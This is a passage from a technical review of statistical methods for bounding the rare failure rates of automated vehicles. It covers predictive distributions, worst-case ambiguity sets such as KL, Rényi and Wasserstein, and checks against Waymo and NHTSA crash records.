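This probability is always higher than α and does not depend on the true mean. The same applies when a developer lengthens a car's following distance until its simulated failure probability meets a target. If the disturbance is exponential and the target is 10⁻⁶, the expected failure probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ with 100 observations and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 20.

Designing to the predictive distribution removes this excess. With 100 observations, the developer would design the system to withstand disturbances up to 14.8 times the estimated mean instead of 13.8 times, and the expected failure probability would be exactly 10⁻⁶.

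This exact match depends on the prior and on the type of distribution. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, explain that for many models no single prior makes predictive probabilities match real frequencies at every level. They derive priors that keep the mismatch small, with the option of giving more weight to rare events. The prior matters little in the toy problem, where switching to Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, lowers the predictive failure probability by about 11% with 100 observations.

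### One averaged number or a distribution

Structural engineers have long debated which of these figures to report. Der Kiureghian (2001), in *Analysis of Structural Reliability under Model and Statistical Uncertainties*, derives a point estimate, a predictive estimate and bounds.

The case for the predictive average is strongest when the loss from a decision is proportional to the number of failures, because the expected number depends only on the average. Jyrkama and Pandey go further in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, a study of pipes in nuclear plants, and argue that the uncertainty in the overall failure probability depends only on sampling error. That is correct if "overall" means averaged over the parameters as well as the disturbances. The average is then a single number for a given data set and prior, and new data would change that number rather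 than narrow an interval around it.

But no fleet should expect to see failures at the average frequency. With 100 observations in the toy problem, the average is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, while the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The true probability has only about a one-in-five chance of being above the average. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* notes that if a model's distributions contain only real variability, its result is the long-run proportion of systems that meet the requirement. The result loses that meaning if the distributions also include the analyst's ignorance. Li also argues against presenting a failure probability as a single precise number when data are scarce.

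Averaging also hides that all the vehicles in a fleet share the same unknown parameters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the failure probability per episode is 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁵, so the average is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who reports only the average gives the correct expected number of failures in a million episodes, 1.09, but understates the risk of a very bad outcome, because there is a 10% chance that the expected number is 10.

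| Outcome over a million episodes | Probability using only the average | Probability using both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 34% | 81% |
| Five or more failures | 0.5% | 9.7% |

The average understates the chance of getting through the million episodes without a failure and greatly understates the chance of a series of failures. A regulator who could recall the fleet after the first few failures might accept this risk, but would need the distribution to see it.

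Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate also helps in deciding whether to collect more data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. A wide distribution of failure probabilities therefore suggests that more data might change the decision, which the average alone cannot show.

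Estimating a single failure rate, averaged over the uncertain parameters, used to take less computation than estimating an interval. *Epistemic Uncertainty Management in Rare Event Probability Estimation* (Chabridon, 2020) compares a nested method, which runs a complete simulation study for each parameter value, with an augmented method, which draws new parameters for every run. The augmented method needs only one loop but gives only the average. For short episodes, testers can now report both the average and the interval without running more simulations, because they can reweight stored runs to each posterior draw just as they would to each bootstrap refit.

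### Learned models and ensembles

Refitting a neural traffic model 1,000 times usually takes too much compute. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) lists the "cheap bootstrap" among newer methods. It needs only a few refits and widens the interval to compensate. With five refits, the tester multiplies their scatter around the original estimate by 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The theory assumes that the estimate's errors are roughly normal, which is more plausible for log P than for P and is hard to verify for a neural network.

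Another option is an ensemble of networks. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) trains an ensemble on resampled driving trajectories to measure the uncertainty of the driving system itself. A tester could do the same with the traffic model. Drawing a network at random for each episode and pooling the results gives an averaged failure probability, while running a separate study with each network gives a distribution of failure probabilities.

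Small ensembles give only a rough idea of the spread. If five networks produce five failure probabilities, a sixth network trained in the same way has a one-in-three chance of producing one outside their range. The networks may also share errors, since they all learn from recordings that contain few or no crashes.

In the 2025 comparison by de Gelder and colleagues, normalizing flows gave different collision probabilities from one training run to the next, even on identical data, because training starts from random values. The spread across runs was far too small to cover the 40-fold difference from the kernel estimate.

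### How much driving data is enough

*How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) was an early attempt to answer this question statistically, using car-following data. de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, point out that the 2017 paper treats each moment's measurements separately instead of as part of whole driving scenarios. They estimate how far a fitted density is likely to be from the true one, measured by the squared difference between the two over all parameter values. This error falls as data accumulate, so an analyst can extrapolate the trend to estimate how much data is needed to reach a chosen threshold.

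They applied this to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving, each described by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. For a threshold of 0.003, about 800 events were enough if deceleration was assumed to be independent of the other two parameters, compared with about 28,000 without that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, it introduces an error that the measure does not include.

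De Gelder and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 0.001 for analysing edge cases. Extending their fitted curves to that threshold gives about 54,000 events if independence is assumed and 13 million if it is not, or roughly 1,200 and 270,000 hours of similar driving. These are very long extrapolations, but they show how quickly the amount of data needed grows as the threshold falls.

For a failure rate, the interval itself is a better guide, as de Gelder and Op den Camp argue, because it depends only on the part of the density where the system crashes. In their cut-in example, the standard error is 73% of the estimate. If the error falls with the inverse square root of the amount of data, reducing it to 10% would take 54 times as much driving, or about 3,400 hours. Kernel estimates usually improve more slowly, and a safer system would need even more data.

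Redundant sensors can reduce the amount of test data needed, as long as their failures are not strongly correlated. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. Under the example's assumptions, testing the sensors separately cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

### When the model family is wrong

Huang and colleagues state in their 2019 study that their method assumes the true distribution belongs to the fitted family. In the toy problem, by the formula 19/√n, about 2,900 observations are enough to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of two, although failures occur only once in 3.5 million draws. This small sample is enough because the distribution is assumed to be normal, so the failure probability can be calculated from the estimated standard deviation.

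Suppose the data instead come from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1. If we fit a normal distribution to 10,000 observations, the parametric bootstrap typically gives an interval of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷, while the true failure probability is 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. The plain bootstrap interval would be nearly twice as wide, because occasional extreme values make the estimated standard deviation less stable. A clear difference between the two intervals is therefore a useful warning that the normal family is wrong, but both are far below the true probability, and more data would narrow them around the wrong value. A Bayesian posterior restricted to normal distributions has the same problem.

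For example, the 2016 lane-change study used a Pareto distribution for the reciprocal of the gap, whereas the 2019 study used an exponential. The 1.5-fold increase in the upper limit covers uncertainty about the exponential's mean but not the choice between the two families. To cover that choice, a tester has to compute the failure rate over a set of models that includes both families.

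## Bounding the failure rate over a set of possible models

The simplest way to cover two possible families of distribution is to fit both and report the higher failure rate. In the earlier lane-change example with failure at 15 times the mean, the tester would report the Pareto's 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the exponential's 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. But this method covers only the families that the tester thought to fit. An ambiguity set instead contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal model, whatever its form, and the tester looks for the largest failure probability among them.

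Let p be the probability of the failure set A under the nominal model P. The worst case is

q_max = sup { Q(A) : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

where D measures how much an alternative model Q differs from P. The limit ρ is what Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, call the tolerance level or ambiguity radius. The bound is valid if the true distribution lies in the set. Whether it is low enough to be useful depends mainly on the choice of D, and the most common choice works badly for rare failures.

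### The Kullback–Leibler worst case

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

D(Q‖P) = ∫ log(dQ/dP) dQ

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Finding the worst case looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but for a single event it reduces to one equation. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give a short proof. Take any Q in the set, and replace its likelihood ratio inside the failure set by the average there, and outside it by the average there. The probability of failure stays the same, and the divergence cannot increase, because averaging never increases the mean of a convex function. The search therefore only has to cover distributions that multiply the nominal density by one constant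 inside A and another outside. The worst case is the largest q for which

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

The tester needs only p and the radius, so the calculation takes no new simulations.

In the toy problem, p is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 has a KL divergence of 0.0097 from the nominal model and a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who wants to allow for a 10% error in the standard deviation might therefore choose a radius of 0.0097. The worst-case failure probability over that set is 1.3 × 10⁻³, about 4,550 times p and nearly 500 times the failure probability at a standard deviation of 1.1.

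The gap arises because changes to the probability of rare events add very little to the KL divergence. Raising the standard deviation changes the density everywhere, and nearly all of the resulting divergence of 0.0097 comes from the ordinary range of x. The worst-case distribution barely changes that range, lowering the density below 5 by 0.13%, but it multiplies the density above 5 by 4,550. Reaching a failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ in this way would require a divergence of only 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 1/2,600 of what the set allows.

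For the same reason, the bound depends only weakly on the system's nominal failure probability p. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that as p becomes very small, the worst-case failure probability over the KL ball shrinks only in proportion to ρ/log(1/p). A system with a nominal failure probability of 10⁻⁹, nearly 300 times lower than in the toy problem, still has a worst case of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ at the same radius.

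Blanchet and Murthy (2016) note in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* that a KL set of any positive radius contains distributions whose tail probabilities fall only as fast as 1/(log P(X > x))², where P is the nominal distribution. If P is exponential, such a tail falls like 1/x², which gives infinite variance. Blanchet and Murthy consider these worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

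### Episodes with many steps

If the errors at each step are independent under both models, the KL divergence for an episode is the sum of the divergences for its steps. If they are not, each term in the sum is the step's divergence given the earlier errors, averaged over those errors. A 10% error in the standard deviation at each of 100 steps gives an episode a divergence of 0.97.

In the earlier example, an episode fails when 100 independent errors add up to more than 50. Raising every standard deviation by 10% gives a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, the same as with one step. The KL divergence of the resulting episode distribution from the nominal one is 0.97, and the worst-case failure probability over all episode distributions within that divergence is 8.3%. With 1,000 steps and the same nominal failure probability, the divergence is 9.7 and the worst case is 68%.

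A tester can reduce this growth by limiting the divergence at each step separately, which prevents the worst-case distribution from concentrating all of the allowed divergence in a few disastrous episodes. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) similarly uses a separate ambiguity set for the disturbance at each time step, and computes the worst-case probability that a controlled system stays within a safe region. A per-step limit still allows the errors to be biased in the same direction at every step. In the 100-step example, shifting the mean of every error by 0.14 stays within a KL divergence of 0.0097 per step and raises the failure probability to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

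### Other ambiguity sets on the same example

The next table compares worst cases for the one-step toy problem. The first five sets are each just large enough to contain the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1. The last two assume the nominal model is exactly right up to x = 3 and restrict only the shape of the density beyond that point.

| Set of models | What the set restricts | Bound on failure probability | Ratio to nominal |
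|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | Standard deviation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| Rényi, all orders | Averages of many powers of the likelihood ratio | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 18 |
| Chi-squared | Average squared likelihood ratio | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 280 |
| KL | Average log likelihood ratio | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4,550 |
| Wasserstein | Distance that probability moves | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 9,300 |
| Convex tail | Density beyond 3 flattens out as it falls | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,100 |
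| Monotone tail | Density beyond 3 never rises | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 4,700 |

All seven sets allow for some error in the same nominal model, yet the bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. A worst-case failure rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the type of set and its radius.

### Limiting the likelihood ratio

The most direct restriction is a cap on the likelihood ratio. If no outcome can be more than B times as likely as under the nominal model, the failure probability is at most Bp. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its bounds with a cap of e, or about 2.7, and a KL divergence of at most 0.5. In the toy problem, the cap would limit the failure probability to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷, while the KL limit alone would allow it to reach 4.5%.

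Birrell and colleagues consider a cap on the density ratio untenable in many cases, because it requires the true tail to fall at least as fast as the nominal one. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 exceeds any cap, because the ratio of its density to the nominal density is 8 at x = 5, 235 at x = 8, and grows without limit. Caps also multiply over an episode, so a cap of 1.1 at each of 100 steps allows a ratio of nearly 14,000 for the whole episode.

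Rényi divergences are a compromise. They limit the average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power α greater than 1, so a very large ratio costs much more than it does in a KL set. If M is the largest value of this average that the set allows, then

q ≤ (M p^(α−1))^(1/α)

With α = 2, the restriction is equivalent to a limit on the chi-squared divergence. Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the exact worst case under this limit as q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)), as long as this is below 1. ρ is half the usual chi-squared divergence, or 0.0114 in the toy problem. The worst case falls roughly with the square root of p, so cutting the failure rate under the nominal model by a factor of 100 lowers the worst case by a factor of about 10.

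Limiting a higher power gives a bound that follows p more closely. Birrell and colleagues construct a set that limits all powers at once, taking the limits from two normal distributions with different standard deviations. When these are 1 and 1.1, their formula gives the table's bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, less than twice the probability under the wider distribution. They find that the Rényi bound is tighter than the KL bound only for sufficiently rare events, and suggest computing both and using the smaller.

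These sets give a smaller bound, but they exclude heavy-tailed distributions. The Student-t distribution that gave the toy problem a failure probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ has a KL divergence of only 0.047 from the nominal model, but its Rényi divergence is infinite for every α above 1, so no Rényi set around a normal distribution contains it, however large the radius. A tester who reports 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ therefore assumes that the model doesn't have the error in shape that affected the failure probability most earlier.

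If the nominal model has a heavy tail, a Rényi set allows a heavier one, by a controlled amount. Blanchet and Murthy show that if the nominal tail has shape parameter γ, the worst-case tail has shape parameter γ/(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, a tail that falls like 1/x⁴ becomes one that falls like 1/x². They suggest choosing a lower α when the modeller has less confidence in the fitted tail.

### Moving probability over a distance

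The models in a KL or Rényi set can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the nominal model. If a tester assumes that x is uniform between −5 and 5, the worst-case probability that x > 5 is zero, however large the set's radius is.

Wasserstein sets avoid this restriction because they limit only how far probability moves. The version in the table limits the root-mean-square distance moved. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate for the uniform distribution is 6.7%.

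Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use a known result that turns the worst case into an ordinary probability. It equals the nominal probability of an enlarged failure set, which contains every point within some distance u of the original. The value of u is the one at which moving all the added points into the original set would use up the radius:

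E[d(X)²; d(X) ≤ u] = ρ²

where d(X) is the distance from X to the failure set, and the average counts only points with d(X) ≤ u. In the toy problem, a radius of 0.1 moves the boundary from 5 to 2.79, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.79 with probability 2.7 × 10⁻³.

This bound also falls slowly as failures become rarer. If the nearest failure is r standard deviations from the centre, a share ρ²/r² of all episodes can be moved from the centre to that point without exceeding the radius. Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst case falls no faster than 1/r² as r grows, whereas the nominal probability falls roughly like exp(−r²/2). In one of their examples, failure is a wedge-shaped region in two dimensions and the radius is 0.001. The worst case is 2.4 × 10⁻³ when the tip of the wedge is 2 standard deviations away and 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ when it is 5 away. The nominal probabilities are about 1.4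 × 10⁻³ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the worst case is 1.8 times the nominal probability at 2 standard deviations and 360 times at 5.

Ahn and colleagues developed a precise importance sampler that estimates both u and the final probability. For the wedge at 5 standard deviations, ten million samples gave a 95% relative error of 0.04%, compared with 20% for crude Monte Carlo.

Birghila and colleagues find that, for heavy-tailed nominal models, the worst-case Wasserstein tail falls at a rate set by the chosen distance, regardless of how fast the nominal tail falls. Better tail data would not change that rate. Wasserstein sets also require choosing how to compare different disturbances, such as how many metres of position error count the same as 1 m/s² of extra braking, and the worst case depends on that choice.

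### Assuming a shape for the tail

Another approach constrains the tail directly instead of using a distance. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) assume only that the density beyond a threshold a never rises, or that it is convex, meaning that it falls ever more gently. Nearly all standard distributions satisfy both conditions far enough into the tail. They then use data to constrain the probability of exceeding a, the density at a and, for a convex tail, the slope of the density at a. If all these constraints hold together with 95% confidence, the largest failure probability they allow is a 95% upper confidence limit.

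The calculation for the toy problem is simple if the values at a = 3 are known exactly. The nominal model puts a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³ beyond 3. A density that never rises can be very low and extend far, so almost all of that probability can lie beyond 5. A convex density has to start at the normal density's height at 3 and cannot fall more steeply than the normal density does there. At least 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the probability must therefore lie between 3 and 3.34, so at most 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ can lie beyond 5. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) shows that this is typical, since the worst convex tail is always either extremely light or extremely heavy.

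Raising the threshold tightens the bound if there are enough data. With a = 4, the convex bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 52 times the nominal figure. But only one observation in 32,000 exceeds 4, so a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none that could be used to estimate the density there. Bai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between conservativeness and variance. They also limit quantities such as the average size of the values beyond a, which rules out some of the most extreme tails.

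Shape constraints suit problems with a single natural measure of danger, such as the lowest time to collision in each encounter, because they replace the generalized Pareto formula used to extrapolate from near misses. They fail if the tail of the distribution has a second hump, which distracted drivers could produce.

### Keeping the tail's rate of decay

*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) designs an ambiguity set that avoids inflating the worst-case risk as excessively as other sets do. The method estimates the tail at a level where data are available, such as the most extreme 1% of 10,000 observations, and extrapolates further with extreme value theory. It then builds the ambiguity set around the extrapolated tail, using a divergence that grows so quickly with the likelihood ratio that the set excludes any heavier tail.

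One such divergence is the average of e^(r−1) − r, where r is the likelihood ratio. A set with a radius of 0.01 under this divergence would limit the failure probability in the toy problem to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 11 times the nominal figure. But it would also exclude every normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1. The extrapolation therefore has to protect against a wrong tail, and the set covers only smaller errors around it.

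Deo's guarantee concerns the average size of the worst losses, not the probability of crossing a fixed limit. For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case average to the true average approaches 1 as the level becomes more extreme. But a small error in size can correspond to a large error in probability. In the toy problem, x exceeds 5 nearly four times as often as it exceeds 5.25, although the two levels differ by 5%.

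### Choosing the radius

If the fitted family is correct, the radius can be calculated with standard statistics. With two fitted parameters and n observations, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the fitted one is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 observations, the radius is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the worst-case failure rate in the toy problem is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The KL set gives a loose bound for how much it assumes. A tester who uses no model, draws 10,000 values and sees none above 5 can already say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. The KL set lowers this bound by a factor of only 4.5. For the same amount of data, the previous section's interval that includes input uncertainty has an upper end of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

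If the assumed model family may be wrong, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the fitted model's divergence from the truth does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. Centring a KL-divergence set on the raw recordings does not solve this, because the set then contains only reweightings of the recorded values. If none of those values leads to a failure, the worst-case failure rate over the set is zero.

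A more practical method is to choose specific alternatives that the set should contain, such as fits to other cities, years or distribution families, and compute their divergences from the nominal model. The Pareto distribution in the lane-change example has a KL divergence of 0.0013 from the exponential. A KL set of that radius gives a worst case of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 26 times the Pareto's own failure probability. Including the Student-t in the toy problem requires a radius of 0.047 and gives a worst case of 5.3 × 10⁻³, eight times the Student-t's own failure probability. In both examples, the set adds a large margin for distributions that nobody has proposed. Reporting the failure probability under each named alternative is more informative. The worst case over the set can accompany it as a stress test, which is how Birrell and colleagues describe such bounds.

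### Whether a worst case helps a release decision

A regulator who requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ would reject both the toy system, whose KL worst case is 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the system with a nominal probability of 10⁻⁹. The safer system would pass only if the radius were at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. By the 3/n rule, this would take about 500,000 observations, compared with 3 million for a test that counts failures and finds none.

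The worst-case failure rate also adds nothing to a comparison between systems. For any divergence based on the likelihood ratio, it depends only on the nominal failure rate p and the radius of the set, and it never falls as p rises. Two systems tested with the same set therefore keep their nominal order, unless both worst cases reach 1. Real model errors can reverse the ranking if the systems fail for different reasons. The KL calculation cannot show this because it uses a different worst-case distribution for each system, concentrated on that system's own failures.

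That distribution is also implausible in traffic. In the toy problem, it jumps by a factor of more than 4,000 exactly where the system starts to fail, but other drivers do not choose their mistakes to exploit a particular car's weaknesses. Such a distribution is more plausible for a language-model agent whose users are trying to get harmful answers, because those users search for messages that produce them.

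Testers might instead calculate how large the radius can get before the bound exceeds the permitted failure probability. For the toy problem and a limit of 10⁻⁶, this radius is a KL divergence of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to an error of 0.07% in the standard deviation. But the assumed standard deviation could be 5% too low before the actual failure probability reached the limit. A small KL margin is therefore weak evidence that a system is fragile. A low bound is much stronger evidence of safety, provided that the tester can justify the set of models used to compute it. For example, a tester with good physical reasons to rule out heavy-tailed sensor errors could justify a Rényi set.

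### Use in autonomous systems

Few studies have applied ambiguity sets to autonomous systems, and most of those use the sets to control a vehicle rather than to estimate its failure rate. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) build a safety filter that switches between a high-performance controller and a certified backup. To check a possible switching time, the filter simulates samples and compares the share of failures with a threshold that accounts for a Wasserstein set. They tested it on a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet.

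*DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) applies the idea to perception in automated driving. Its planner plans for the worst distribution in a set of normal distributions for an obstacle, with the mean and variance each limited to a range. Because all the distributions are normal, the planner avoids the extreme tails of a KL set but is not protected against errors that are not normally distributed.

Most of the numerical examples in the rare-event literature come from other fields. Birrell and colleagues study a model fitted to 124 battery failures, Ahn and colleagues study a portfolio of options, and Birghila and colleagues study Danish fire insurance claims. Ahn and colleagues know of no earlier efficient simulation method for rare events under model uncertainty, and theirs requires the nominal model to be normal and the failure set to be convex. The failure set is not convex for a system that can fail in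 two opposite directions, like the simulated pendulum in the first section, or for most driving systems. The KL and Rényi bounds have no such requirement, so a tester can apply them to the output of any driving simulator, preferably using the upper confidence limit for p so that the bound also covers simulation uncertainty.

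## Checking the estimate against crash and disengagement records

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the real disturbances follow one of the models in the chosen set, and more simulation cannot show whether they do. Records from deployed vehicles can provide evidence, because they reflect disturbances from real drivers, weather and sensors. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is enough to measure how often they crash but not to check a forecast of fatal crashes.

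### What the records count

US companies report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA, they must report a crash if automated driving was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused, for example, a death, an airbag deployment, a tow or a trip to hospital. Such a crash must be reported even if a human took over a second before impact.

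Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes. According to NHTSA's supporting statement on omb.report, they now must report a minor crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck something. Companies therefore don't have to report it when another car gently bumps an automated car, but they do when the automated car gently bumps another. In data that span the change, the share of reported crashes in which the automated car hit another will rise, even if nothing has changed on the road.

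The raw files also contain many duplicates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, removed duplicates and incidents outside the study's scope, which reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes. One remedy, described in a May 2026 Federal Register notice, is that several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Jang also found that towing is a poor measure of severity. Companies recover any car that cannot resume driving by itself, so in 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

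Police reports, the main source of data on human drivers, leave out many crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for human drivers from researchers at Waymo, cites federal estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with non-fatal injuries are never reported to the police. In San Francisco, a comparison of police and hospital records found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants.

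Insurance claims can include crashes below the police-reporting threshold, but only if someone claims against the vehicle's insurer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. A simulated rate that includes crashes caused by others is not comparable with these figures.

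A tester also has to apply the same definition of a crash to the simulation and the records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) judged that only 159 of 736 federally reported crashes, or 22%, were serious enough that a person might have told the police. Many simulators count any overlap between two vehicles' outlines as a collision. Even a perfect simulator of this kind would appear to predict 4.6 times too many crashes when compared with a police-reportable rate. A tester can avoid this by computing the force of each simulated impact and counting only those above a threshold. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes between vehicles or with fixed objects, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

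### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, released a study in July 2026 of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They read Waymo's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted "maybe" as "yes". For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo did not yet operate there without a driver.

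Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies do not have to report their mileage, so the study gives no rate for any other company.

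The researchers checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal files. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had labelled "yes", 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes, and the researchers concluded that their count was probably too high, if anything. However, because the "no" group is so large, applying these percentages to all three groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, 13% more than the 159 they counted. The true figure is uncertain because police may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi. An error of this size would barely affect the conclusion.

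Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, with about three crashes compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Because there were so few of these crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, accounting only for chance variation.

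Unlike the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's allows for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers do not report, which multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. It also gives more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most. The table shows injury crashes by human drivers per million miles under each method. The middle column shows the IIHS rates with the same correction applied.

| Area | IIHS | IIHS × 1.47 | Waymo's benchmark |
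|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high after the correction, probably in large part because its cars drive mostly in the dense city, while the IIHS figure averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 there is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below the corrected IIHS benchmark. The human benchmark therefore depends on exposure, as a simulated failure rate does.

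As with the Michigan crash rates, it matters whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed over the same distance. The rate of 3.3 is the appropriate benchmark for a simulation that tests one car.

### Measuring a rate is not testing a forecast

The IIHS study and Waymo's figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these roads. Because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than with a crash rate that Waymo predicted, they do not test a simulation's forecast. The measured reduction would still be 82% if Waymo's simulations had predicted a rate ten times too high or too low. Waymo describes the data as validating its safety process after deployment, but its cars could have a low crash rate even if the forecast was inaccurate,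 especially if it was too pessimistic.

To test a forecast, a developer would have to record the predicted rate before deployment, along with the definition of failure, the roads, the operating conditions and the software version. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before examining the model's behaviour in use. The driving studies described earlier are further from such a test. The Leeds researchers compared simulated crash rates with police records, but for human drivers and with very few crashes. The Michigan researchers had calibrated their simulator to crash records beforehand.

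Robotics has a similar gap. Researchers rarely measure whether an AI-written robot program that passes in a simulator also works on a physical robot, according to the survey *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

### How many miles a test takes

If crashes are independent and occur at a rate of λ per mile, the number of crashes in n miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean λn. The chance of no crashes is exp(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Zero crashes in n miles therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. To show at this confidence level that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

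By the same calculation, if a forecast predicts k crashes over the miles driven and none occur, the true crash rate could still be up to 3/k times the forecast rate. For example, if the forecast predicts 0.1 crashes, the true rate could be up to 30 times the forecast rate.

Detecting an error requires more events. Suppose the forecast is ten crashes, and the tester rejects it if 16 or more occur. The tester will reject a correct forecast 4.9% of the time. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the expected number of crashes is 20, and the tester will detect the error 84% of the time. The table gives similar tests for larger errors. Its last column assumes a forecast of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

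| True rate ÷ forecast | Crashes forecast | Reject at | Chance of detection | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 84% | 1 billion |
| 3 | 3.2 | 7 | 84% | 320 million |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2 | 86% | 35 million |

With Waymo's 271 million miles, such a test would have only a 30% chance of detecting a fatal crash rate twice the forecast, but it would easily detect a rate ten times the forecast. At five million miles a week, a billion miles would take almost four years, and the software would change many times in that period. Waymo combines data from all its software versions to get enough miles, so its overall rate cannot be used to test a forecast for a single version.

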